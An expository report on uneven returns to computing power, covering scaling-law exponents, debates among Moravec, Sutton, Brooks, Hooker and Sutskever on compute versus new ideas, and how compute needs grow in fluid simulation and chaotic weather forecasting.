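# Uneven returns to computing power in perception and simulation, and the case for conceptual advances

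## What compute is, and what it means to say it is not enough

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs in a calculation. More compute helps with almost every problem, but how much it helps varies enormously. For decades, some writers have argued that faster computers alone would bring machines that recognise speech, make sense of images, and predict how physical and biological systems behave. Others have replied that some of these problems need new ideas, and that today's methods would still fail on a machine a thousand times faster. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because the two sides often measure different things, and partly because "compute is not enough" has several meanings, which require different evidence.

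### Operations, chips and money

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines the compute of a training run as all the arithmetic in the run. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its output fits the data. For a language model, which learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), the total is easy to estimate. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out the adjustment. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, operations. Using the finished model also takes compute, called inference compute,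 which grows with the length of the answer and the number of attempts.

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. The largest training run it listed in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly four million times as many as in the example above.

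Most of that growth comes from higher spending, not better hardware. Epoch AI estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the performance a dollar bought in AI chips rose about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The estimate uses the chips' peak speeds, which real workloads rarely reach. Training costs have meanwhile risen about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, the two rates give roughly 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the growth in training compute, and better hardware accounts for only about a quarter of it on a logarithmic scale. Hardware's share is similar in Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth for leading models since 2018, in which chips became 1.41 times faster each year, while developers used 1.69 times as many of them and ran them for 1.53 times as long.

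Longer training runs and bigger budgets can increase compute only so far. Training runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and Epoch AI expects the leading developers to reach that length around 2027. It also puts capital spending on AI at already near a trillion dollars a year. Faster computers alone can be counted on for growth of something like 49% a year, so anyone who assumes fivefold growth must also assume that budgets will keep rising.

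### Perception and simulation

A perception task turns sensory data into words, labels or a description of a scene. A speech recogniser, for example, takes a recording and returns the sentence spoken. A simulation task predicts the behaviour of a physical or biological system from a model of its parts and their interactions. A weather forecast, for example, computes tomorrow's wind, pressure and temperature from today's values at many points.

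Perception and simulation use extra compute differently. Nobody has an equation that converts the air pressure at a microphone into a sentence, so programmers must either write rules or let a model learn from examples. The basic equations for the atmosphere have long been known, so the obvious use of extra compute is to solve them on a finer grid. Learned simulators blur this distinction because they predict a system's behaviour from data, without solving its equations step by step.

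### What a scaling law says in numbers

Much of the modern evidence takes the form of scaling laws. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to the results of many runs, that relates a method's error to its compute, data or model size. Often the curve is a power law:

error = (C₀ / C)^α

Here C is compute, C₀ is a constant that depends on the method and the data, and α is the scaling exponent. Multiplying C by ten cuts the error by the same percentage wherever one starts. Halving the error requires multiplying C by 2^(1/α), a factor that rises steeply as α gets smaller.

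Kaplan and colleagues measured the error of language models as a loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. They found that loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.050, provided that model size and data grew suitably alongside it. Since 1/0.05 is 20, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. At an exponent of 0.1, it takes 2¹⁰ times, or about a thousand. The last two columns below convert these factors into years, first for a buyer with a constant budget who gains only from the 49% yearly improvement in chips, then for a developer whose compute grows fivefold a year.

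| Scaling exponent | Compute needed to halve the error | Cut in error from 10× compute | Years to halve, hardware growth only | Years to halve, 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1,000,000× | 11% | 35 | 8.6 |
| 0.1 | about 1,000× | 21% | 17 | 4.3 |
| 0.15 | about 100× | 29% | 12 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 4× | 68% | 3.5 | 0.9 |

Charts tend to hide these differences. Every power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that when the axes are cropped so that the line runs from corner to corner, viewers can learn nothing from its slope. They have to read the numbers on the axes instead. Theory is needed to explain why exponents have the values they do.

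Later work superseded the 2020 figures and changed the form of the curve. According to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), most studies after Kaplan's add a constant, a floor below which the error cannot fall. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model could guess every next word. Subtracting the floor gives higher exponents. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured 0.093 and listed earlier results between 0.092 and 0.154.

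If the loss has a floor, "halving the error" can mean halving the whole loss or only the part above the floor. Suppose the floor is 1.9, the value that Gundlach and colleagues use, and a model's loss is 3.9. Halving the part above the floor brings the loss to 2.9 and, at an exponent of 0.1, takes about a thousand times the compute. Halving the whole loss, to 1.95, means cutting the part above the floor fortyfold, which takes about 10¹⁶ times the compute. No amount of compute can bring the loss to 1.8, because that is below the floor.

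### Returns on which measure?

The same progress can look like stagnation or a boom, depending on which measure one plots. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, cannot exceed 100%, so late gains look small even when the remaining errors are disappearing quickly.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a short formula to show that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. The longest task it completes with probability s then has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a success rate of one half, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases that length tenfold, from about 69 steps to 693.

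The formula does not reduce the compute needed to lower the error, though. Task length here is roughly inversely proportional to the error per step, so if that error fell with compute at an exponent of 0.05, doubling the task length would still take about a million times the compute. But measuring task length instead of error can change how much a gain is worth, because a customer may pay far more for a model that finishes a long job than for one that is slightly more accurate.

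Rating scales bring a different problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Models without this feature gained 6 points a year. Dividing points by training compute would therefore credit compute with a gain that coincided with a new method. A rating also has no natural zero, so 14 points does not mean "twice as good" as 7.

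An average gain across a set of tasks can also hide problems that have stopped responding to compute. The average is the share of tasks that improve multiplied by the average improvement among those tasks. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) shows that it can keep rising with compute while fewer and fewer tasks improve.

Finally, returns depend on how the compute is used. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord compares improving OpenAI's reasoning models with more inference compute and with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A gain that took 100 times the inference compute typically took 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. Two figures for "returns to compute" can therefore be compared only if the measure and the use of the compute are stated for both.

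### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that compute will not solve a problem may be making any of these claims:

1. Faster machines running unchanged programs will not solve it.
2. Scaling existing methods, with larger models and more data as well as more compute, will not solve it.
3. Solving it takes a conceptual advance that compute cannot supply.

Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and people often offer evidence for a weak one in support of a stronger one.

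The claim about unchanged programs is the easiest to test. The test is to run an old program on a new machine without changing its code or data. If the program now does the job, the claim was false for that problem. Many perception programs only get faster. For example, a speech recogniser that performs a fixed set of calculations on each recording produces the same transcript sooner. But if a weather model has an adjustable grid, its operators can use the extra speed to add detail by changing a setting.

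Testing the claim that scaling is not enough requires a method, a target and a compute budget. The claim is refuted if the same method reaches the target at a larger size. It is supported if a curve fitted to the method's error levels off above the target, or has an exponent that puts the target beyond any plausible budget. For example, if error falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05, halving it from a starting point of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 5 × 10³² operations.

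A single failure is much weaker evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reported that more training compute was still improving models, and that leading systems struggled to count the objects in an image and to reason about physical space. Those failures would support the claim that compute is not enough only if larger models of the same kind kept failing, which results from one generation of models cannot show.

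A method can stall because it has run out of data, such as recordings or images, rather than because it needs a new idea. Kaplan and colleagues found that gains shrink when a model grows but its data does not, and that a model eight times larger needed about five times as much data.

The third claim is that a new method is needed and that compute cannot supply it. The first part is false if scaling the old method turns out to be enough. The second is false if an automated search, a program that uses compute to propose and test new methods, finds the missing one. Someone could therefore be right that scaling will fail but wrong that the field must wait for a human insight.

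### Why a conceptual advance is hard to pin down

Here, a conceptual advance means a new method, representation or formulation that achieves results the old method would not have achieved with more compute at a feasible cost. What is feasible depends on the year and the budget, so it helps to ask how the new method changes the curve of performance against compute. The standard measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise under the old method to match the new one's performance.

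Some methods reduce the compute needed by a constant factor. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute at every scale, the scaling exponent stays the same. Without that method, a developer whose compute grows fivefold a year would wait about 17 months for an equivalent gain, and someone relying on hardware growth alone would wait nearly six years. Forethought's essay places most recent algorithmic progress in this category and argues that it does not improve the poor scaling of current methods.

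Other methods change the exponent, so the gain grows with compute. Suppose two methods perform equally at some starting budget, but the old one has an exponent of 0.05 and the new one has an exponent of 0.1. To halve the error, the old method needs a million times the starting budget and the new one needs a thousand times, so the gain is a thousand. If the old method's budget then grew another million-fold, the gain would rise to a million.

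A third possibility is that a new method makes extra compute useful where it was previously worthless. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named words from it and asked for a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Larger models kept the total correct for longer, but models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their own earlier mistakes, and increasing their size did not fix this. Reasoning models did not show the effect. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not complete even four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed more than 100. A model that must answer immediately has no way to use extra inference compute. Written reasoning gives it one, and the old method may not match the result with any amount of compute.

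In practice it is not always clear which of these has happened. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted curves to published results and concluded that changes in the exponents had been negligible. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models side by side and reached a different conclusion about the move from LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time, to Transformers, which compare the tokens of a passage directly. In their runs the Transformer had the better exponent, and its compute-equivalent gain grew as the models improved.

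They also show that the measured gain in efficiency depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger Transformers with one later refinement seems to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when compared with ordinary Transformers.

A method with a better exponent can look worse at first. Suppose it starts with 50% more error than its rival but has an exponent of 0.1 against the rival's 0.05. It stays behind until both have about 3,300 times the starting compute, and then it leads by a growing margin. Researchers who could run only small experiments would have good reason to drop it. So it may be impossible to tell that some ideas are good until more compute is available.

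## The arguments for hardware and for ideas

The best-known arguments for hardware come from Hans Moravec and Rich Sutton. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in the 1990s how fast a computer would have to be to match a human brain, and expected capable programs to appear once such machines were cheap. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2019 that general methods using ever more compute eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge of the problem. Critics have replied that nobody knows which algorithm the hardware should run, that much of the progress credited to compute is due to human design, and that additional compute now brings smaller and smaller gains.

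### From the retina to the whole brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by starting from the retina, because robot vision programs already did similar work. By his account, the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes about 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

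The weak step in Moravec's estimate is scaling up from the retina to the brain by volume. Anders Sandberg, in comments published with the essay, objected that the retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He estimated that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would reduce the total to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. But when he instead counted the signals that pass between small columns of cortex, he got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec thought volume was a better guide than neuron count, because evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one. He conceded that the retina might do more or less computing than average for its size.

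These estimates differ by a factor of up to 10,000, but that matters less than it seems for dating the hardware. At the 49% yearly improvement that Epoch AI measured for AI chips, a 10,000-fold gain takes about 23 years. An estimate of the brain's computing power could therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands and still date the hardware to roughly the right generation.

Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, so an estimate ten times higher would have fitted just as well, with an efficiency of one three-hundredth.

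### Do capable programs follow fast machines?

Moravec's other main premise was that AI improves at the same pace as its researchers' computers. His evidence was a long stagnation between 1960 and 1990, when computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful but AI researchers, whose budgets had shrunk, kept working on machines of about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. For vision, he said that a program could track a white line at 1 MIPS and follow a road at 100 MIPS, but would need about 10,000 MIPS to find solid objects in clutter.

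But the programs also changed as machines got faster. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec's own history therefore suggests that faster machines made learning worthwhile, and it doesn't support the idea that unchanged programs succeed on faster machines.

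The economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because they thought processor speed limited progress in those fields. They worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was the knowledge a program had. If they were right, progress on those problems need not follow improvements in hardware at all. Moravec answered that most human skill is unconscious and needs trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second, which concedes a good part of the objection.

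Hanson also asked whether, if computer speed determines how fast AI progresses, a funder should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec tested this in a toy model, in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20, when their machines reach 100 million MIPS. Ten researchers with the same total budget have enough computing power by year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time, because many advances depend on luck, and lucky discoveries are more likely when more people are trying. He too thought ideas were necessary, but he expected them to keep coming as long as enough people had good machines to experiment on.

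Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, was less confident. He cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, whose promoters had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would perform each second, but which achieved little. He wrote that speed and the right structure are both necessary. Moravec replied that a human brain is only about 1,000 times larger than a mouse's, whereas by his estimate AI researchers had been working with a hundred million times less computing power than a human brain. With a gap that large, an AI program's failure is little evidence of whether its design was sound.

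### How the forecasts turned out

Moravec got his dates by extrapolating prices. The newest machine in his data, a 1997 personal computer, delivered about 119 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS for the same price takes almost 20 doublings. That would happen in 2017 if computing power per dollar doubled every year, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, or in about 2027 if it doubled every 18 months.

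| Moravec's expectation in 1998 | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The largest supercomputers exceed 100 million MIPS | about 2008 | Met: one reached 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2008 |
| Robots perceive and move as well as a lizard | 2010 | Missed |
| Cheap computers reach 100 million MIPS | 2020s | Roughly met in 2022 |
| Machines match people even at locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction | about 2048 | Open |

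The 2022 entry refers to Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that sold for $1,599 (about $900 in 1997 money) and performs about 80 trillion operations a second at its peak. This comparison is generous, because an operation on a graphics card does less general work than an instruction on a 1997 processor. But even if the card fell short by a factor of four, growth of 49% a year would make up the difference in about three and a half years, well before 2030.

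The hardware forecasts were good. As early as 2020, Gwern judged in *Scaling hypothesis* that they were holding up. The robot forecasts were less accurate. Moravec hoped that useful household robots would become a mass market within a decade, but only robot vacuum cleaners did. He also compared rising computer power to a flood that would cover arithmetic first, then chess, and finally social interaction and hand-eye coordination. But computers became good at conversation long before they became good at hand-eye coordination.

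His estimate covers only the computer needed to run a mind, so it leaves out training, which takes most of the compute that modern systems need. He did expect manufacturers to train robots' programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own. But a computer 1,000 times as fast as his figure for the brain would take about 160 years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4.

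### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, yet most researchers work as if their compute were fixed. They therefore build human knowledge of the problem into their methods. This is satisfying and helps at first, but the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge makes the method harder to improve with more compute. Search, which tries out many possible moves or solutions, and learning from data keep improving as compute grows.

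He supported this with four examples. Deep search beat Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that used much more computation beat systems that relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learn from examples replaced hand-designed features.

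Sutton's four examples are all successes. He did not count the general methods that had plenty of compute and still failed, such as the inference machines that Duch had in mind. He also set no date for "the long run", so it is always possible to say that a method that has failed so far will succeed later.

Putting scaling exponents into the argument makes it easier to test. Suppose built-in knowledge cuts a method's error by 20%. A general method with an exponent of 0.05 needs about 87 times the compute for the same cut. Hardware growth alone would take 11 years to supply that, much longer than a typical research project, while a developer whose compute grows fivefold a year would reach it in under three years. With an exponent of 0.5, the general method needs only about 1.6 times the compute, which hardware growth would supply in a little over a year. Sutton attributed the bitter lesson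 to the falling cost of computation, but for methods with small exponents it has also depended on rising budgets.

### Hardware without an algorithm

The economist Arnold Kling argued the opposite in a short post on EconLog (2010): "Raw computer power is not enough to solve complex problems." He was criticizing the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and thought it silly to predict that brain emulation, the copying of a brain in software, will arrive once a computer has as many logic gates as a brain has neurons. One reader who had worked on simulations of neurons agreed, and pointed out that simulating even a single synapse, the junction between two neurons, takes many gates.

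That objection is strong against emulation but weaker against Moravec, who asked how much compute a program needs to match the results of a piece of the brain, however the program works internally. Kling's example was speech recognition, whose accuracy had supposedly stopped improving in 2001. Nine years after Kling wrote, Sutton listed speech recognition among the victories of compute. Both men had evidence, because the field had changed its methods in between. Kling also proposed that the more open-ended a problem is, the further away its solution will be. Language models, which can write about almost any subject, are evidence against that rule.

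Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave a more developed version of the objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He attacked every attempt to predict the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the resources that biology uses. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI should have arrived when engineers first supplied a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy differently. Yudkowsky held that they also use computation differently, so the amount the brain uses is a poor guide to how much an unknown algorithm will need.

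Moravec had a partial answer to Yudkowsky's objection, since he began with the retina, whose function programs could already perform. But the retina is only about a hundred-thousandth of the brain. The objection applies in full to nearly all the rest, because he had no program to compare with it.

Readers disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had been fair to Moravec. In a 1988 book, Moravec predicted that a machine capable of 10 trillion operations a second, his estimate for the brain at the time, would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Some commenters took this as a forecast only of hardware, after which serious research could begin. Another quoted a heading from the same book, "Human equivalence in 40 years", which sounds as if Moravec also expected human-equivalent minds in 2028.

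Replying to Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman, who studies AI forecasting, defended the use of compute in forecasts. He argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so compute was the largest source of change. He added that many software improvements consist of learning to use new hardware. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, asked in return whether any reasonable amount of compute would let the search methods of old chess programs match AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, or let a 1960s-style chatbot match GPT-3.

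Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested a way to reconcile the two. In his account, every algorithm benefits from more compute within some range, beyond which the returns fall steeply. New algorithms are better mainly because their range is wider. Near the bottom of the range, old and new algorithms may perform about equally well.

Chess figures from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, fit this picture. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the computation the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. By the standard of 1995, hardware contributed more. But for reaching the standard of 2015, software looked far more important to Christiano, because nobody could scale the old program that far. If Xu is right, someone who studies only past successes will credit hardware,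 even though going beyond an algorithm's range takes a new idea.

### The human work inside the successes

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, replied to Sutton within days. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that people still supplied knowledge but had moved it to where it was harder to see.

Brooks's main example was the convolutional network, then the standard method for labelling images. Its designers build in the fact that an object stays the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this from data would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. In this report's terms, he was claiming an enormous compute-equivalent gain from one human insight. Sutton had also mentioned convolution, but as a sign of how little needs to be built into modern networks.

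Brooks then gave the example of a network for self-driving cars that lacked such knowledge and mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People do not make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and they perceive a stable colour even when the light changes. Brooks regarded adding training images until the network learns colour as another way of building in knowledge, since people have to collect and label the images. People also choose the network's structure and how it trains.

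This is a good objection to the claim that compute alone produced the progress, but a weaker one to Sutton's advice. Designing one network that can learn thousands of categories takes human ingenuity, but the same design performs better with more data and compute, while a hand-written description of a stop sign does not. One of Brooks's readers thought that Brooks and Sutton were both right. The reader wrote that useful built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones, and that nobody has a general method for finding it.

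Brooks also wanted to count everything a solution consumes or emits, including money, electricity and carbon. Self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computing, 125 times what a brain uses. He reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. That slowdown has not happened for AI chips, whose speed has doubled about every two years since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Brooks expected chip designers to compensate for the slowdown by specialising, which he counted as still more human ingenuity.

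### The case from diminishing returns

By 2024, critics could accept Sutton's history and still doubt that the pattern would continue. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) disputed the assumption that greater scale improves performance. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, made a detailed case for doubt in an essay about laws that single out AI models by their training compute.

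Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, pointed to small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B, which has about 22 times as many parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of entries on a public leaderboard and found that more and more models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

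Training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion. Multiplying parameters by tokens shows that Falcon took about five times the compute, although it has about 22 times the parameters. Falcon still performed worse, so the example holds, but less strongly. Because Llama-3 is also newer, the comparison is evidence of algorithmic progress and better data, but it does not show that a larger Llama-3 would have been no better than the small one.

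Hooker's broader thesis, that the return on each unit of compute depends on how good the algorithms and designs are, is easier to defend. Removing duplicates from training data and choosing the data more carefully can make up for a smaller model. Training a model to follow instructions makes it much more useful for little compute. The kind of hardware can matter as much as the amount. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same job with two such cores and four graphics processors.

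In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker extended the argument to prediction. Scaling laws reliably forecast the loss in a model's initial training, but they are much less reliable for predicting how it will do on particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho supported this in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), which reanalysed existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Small changes in experimental set-up could completely alter the trend. Unpredictable returns are not necessarily small, though, because a forecast also fails when performance jumps suddenly instead of stalling.

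Hooker expected future gains from inference compute, synthetic data (training examples that models generate) and better ways for people to work with AI. The first two use a great deal of compute, so the argument is mostly about making models bigger and much less about whether compute will continue to matter.

Ilya Sutskever's doubts about scaling attracted more attention because he had helped to create the methods involved. He co-authored AlexNet, the image recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and was later chief scientist of OpenAI. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment, whereas nobody can promise that research will produce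 anything. But he also said that text for training will run out, and he did not believe that multiplying the scale by 100 would transform everything.

Sutskever worried most that models generalise much worse than people. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. He accepted that evolution could explain such quick learning in vision and movement, which animals have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, but not in mathematics and programming, which are far too recent. If people learn those quickly too, he reasoned, they probably have a better way of learning that AI researchers have yet to find. He declined to describe his own ideas about what it might be.

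Sutskever thought that finding it would not take the largest computers. AlexNet's creators used two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64, equivalent to perhaps two of today's. Patel objected that researchers adopted the Transformer because it kept working as they gave it more compute, and Sutskever agreed. An idea may take little compute to try but a lot to confirm. Sutskever also has a stake in the question. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion in total, while a company like OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, according to public estimates that Patel cited.

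### Where the two sides agree

None of these writers believes that faster machines running unchanged programs would be enough. Sutton ends by asking for new methods that can discover facts about space, objects or symmetry, and he wants researchers to build in only those methods, not their own discoveries. Even in his account of speech recognition, progress came when compute was plentiful and someone had found a way to use it well.

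The advocates of ideas also see a role for compute. Hooker calls size the least risky way to get further gains. Sutskever thinks that many good ideas of the 1990s convinced no one because computers were too small to demonstrate them, and that much more compute still helps anyone who wants to build the best possible system. Soon after the interview, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

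Sutton and Brooks disagree about where researchers should spend their effort. Sutton would drop any idea that stops improving as compute grows. Brooks would keep one that saves enough data and electricity, even if a larger network could eventually learn the same thing. Brooks's policy is better when returns to compute have a small exponent and the budget is fixed, while Sutton's is better when budgets grow rapidly.

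### What researchers said in 2025, and what followed

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report its presidential panel published in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. About two thirds of the respondents were academics.

The result shows that only a minority of those who replied were confident in scaling alone, but the question was imprecise. It specified no date or compute budget, and AGI has no agreed test. Answers could also depend on whether respondents counted the new reasoning models as a current approach. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, identified a similar problem in the scaling hypothesis itself. Experiments can refute the weak version, that error falls as a power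 of compute, but not the strong version, that new abilities emerge as error falls, because the strong version does not specify which abilities will appear or when.

Events since then have counted most against the view that progress was already petering out. Dubach reported in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (January 2026) that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw only marginal improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and called it a textbook case of diminishing returns. But progress on Epoch AI's index sped up when reasoning models arrived, as people who put ideas first would expect from a new method. In 2026, AI systems also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

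Sutskever's clarification has held up, since improvement did not stall. The proofs make it harder to argue that poor generalisation keeps models from the most demanding intellectual work, but they do not show that models learn from as few examples as people do, which was his complaint. His prediction about a hundredfold increase in scale remains untested. Grok 4, released before the interview, still had the largest training run on Epoch AI's list in mid-2026. At fivefold growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years.

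Hooker's warning about prediction now looks stronger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says scaling laws have held across a millionfold range of model sizes but could break down beyond it. It adds that they predict technical measures, not value to users. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied. In August 2026, *Small-Scale Experiments* cited a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those derived from small models unreliable.

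It is much less clear that scaling is dying, even slowly. *Is AI progress slowing down?* called announcements of scaling's death premature when the industry was shifting its attention from larger models to inference compute, and warned against trusting industry leaders who changed their minds so readily. The growth of training compute had not slowed by 2026 either, but investors can be wrong, and spending on compute is not evidence that it is worthwhile.

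## What theory says about which problems gain from compute

How much a problem gains from more compute depends on how fast the compute it needs rises with the quality of the answer. For some kinds of work, a short calculation gives that rate, or at least a first estimate. The rates differ greatly between solving equations on a grid, forecasting a chaotic system, searching through possibilities and learning from examples.

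### Finer grids

A simulation of air or water usually divides space into cells and computes the flow in each cell at a series of moments. Halving each cell's width in all three dimensions produces eight times as many cells. The time step normally has to shrink too, because common numerical schemes become unstable if the fluid crosses more than about one cell per step. Halving both the cell width and the time step takes 8 × 2, or 16, times the work. With hardware growth of 49% a year, computing power increases 16-fold in about seven years.

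The gain in accuracy depends on the scheme. If the error falls with the square of the cell width, halving the width with 16 times the work cuts the error to a quarter. That is a scaling exponent of 0.5, which is excellent by the standard of language models. Halving the width can also take less work than this. *Horizontal resolution impact on short- and long-range forecast error* (Buizza, 2010) compared six grids for one weather model. Going from a 50 km grid to a 25 km grid took only 6.7 times the computing time, because the number of vertical layers stayed the same and the time step shrank only from 20 minutes to 12.

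Turbulence is harder, because the flow itself determines how fine the grid must be. The required resolution depends on the Reynolds number, Re, which is the speed of the flow times the size of the object or channel, divided by the fluid's viscosity (its resistance to shearing, relative to its density). The ratio of the largest eddies' size to the smallest grows as Re^(3/4), so a grid that resolves every eddy in three dimensions needs about Re^(9/4) cells. The number of time steps also grows as Re^(3/4), so the total work grows as Re³, and simulating a flow ten times faster takes a thousand times the work. *Direct numerical simulation of water-ethanol flows in a T-mixer* (2016) gives the same cubic rule and describes such simulations as prohibitive at high Reynolds numbers.

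### Chaos and the value of precision

In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow exponentially until the forecast is no better than a guess. If errors double every 1.5 days, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by 1.5 days. Cutting the error a thousandfold, or about ten halvings, adds 15 days. If the initial error shrinks in proportion to the width of the grid cells, which would also require much denser observations, each additional 1.5 days takes 16 times as much computation as the previous 1.5 days.

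Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, ran an experiment that fits this rule. They started groups of ten forecasts from nearly identical states, first with differences as large as the real uncertainty about the weather and then with differences a tenth as large. The tenfold cut extended useful forecasts by up to five days. This matches a doubling time of 1.5 days, since errors need about 3.3 doublings, or five days, to grow tenfold.

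But the doubling time varies. Buizza lists estimates that fell from five days in 1966 to between 1.1 and 1.4 days for the winter of 2000–01, partly because finer grids represent small, fast motions that coarser grids left out.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz had argued in 1969 that this speeding-up makes the range of forecasts finite. Errors in a cloud double sooner than errors in a storm, and errors in the small eddies within the cloud double sooner still. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a worked example. A model forecasts storms seven days ahead, and each halving of its grid brings in errors that grow twice as fast as the previous ones. The first halving then adds 3.5 days, the next 1.75 days, and so on:

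7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Three halvings take 4,096 times the work and extend the forecast to 13.1 days. Beyond that, no amount of compute can extend it by another full day.

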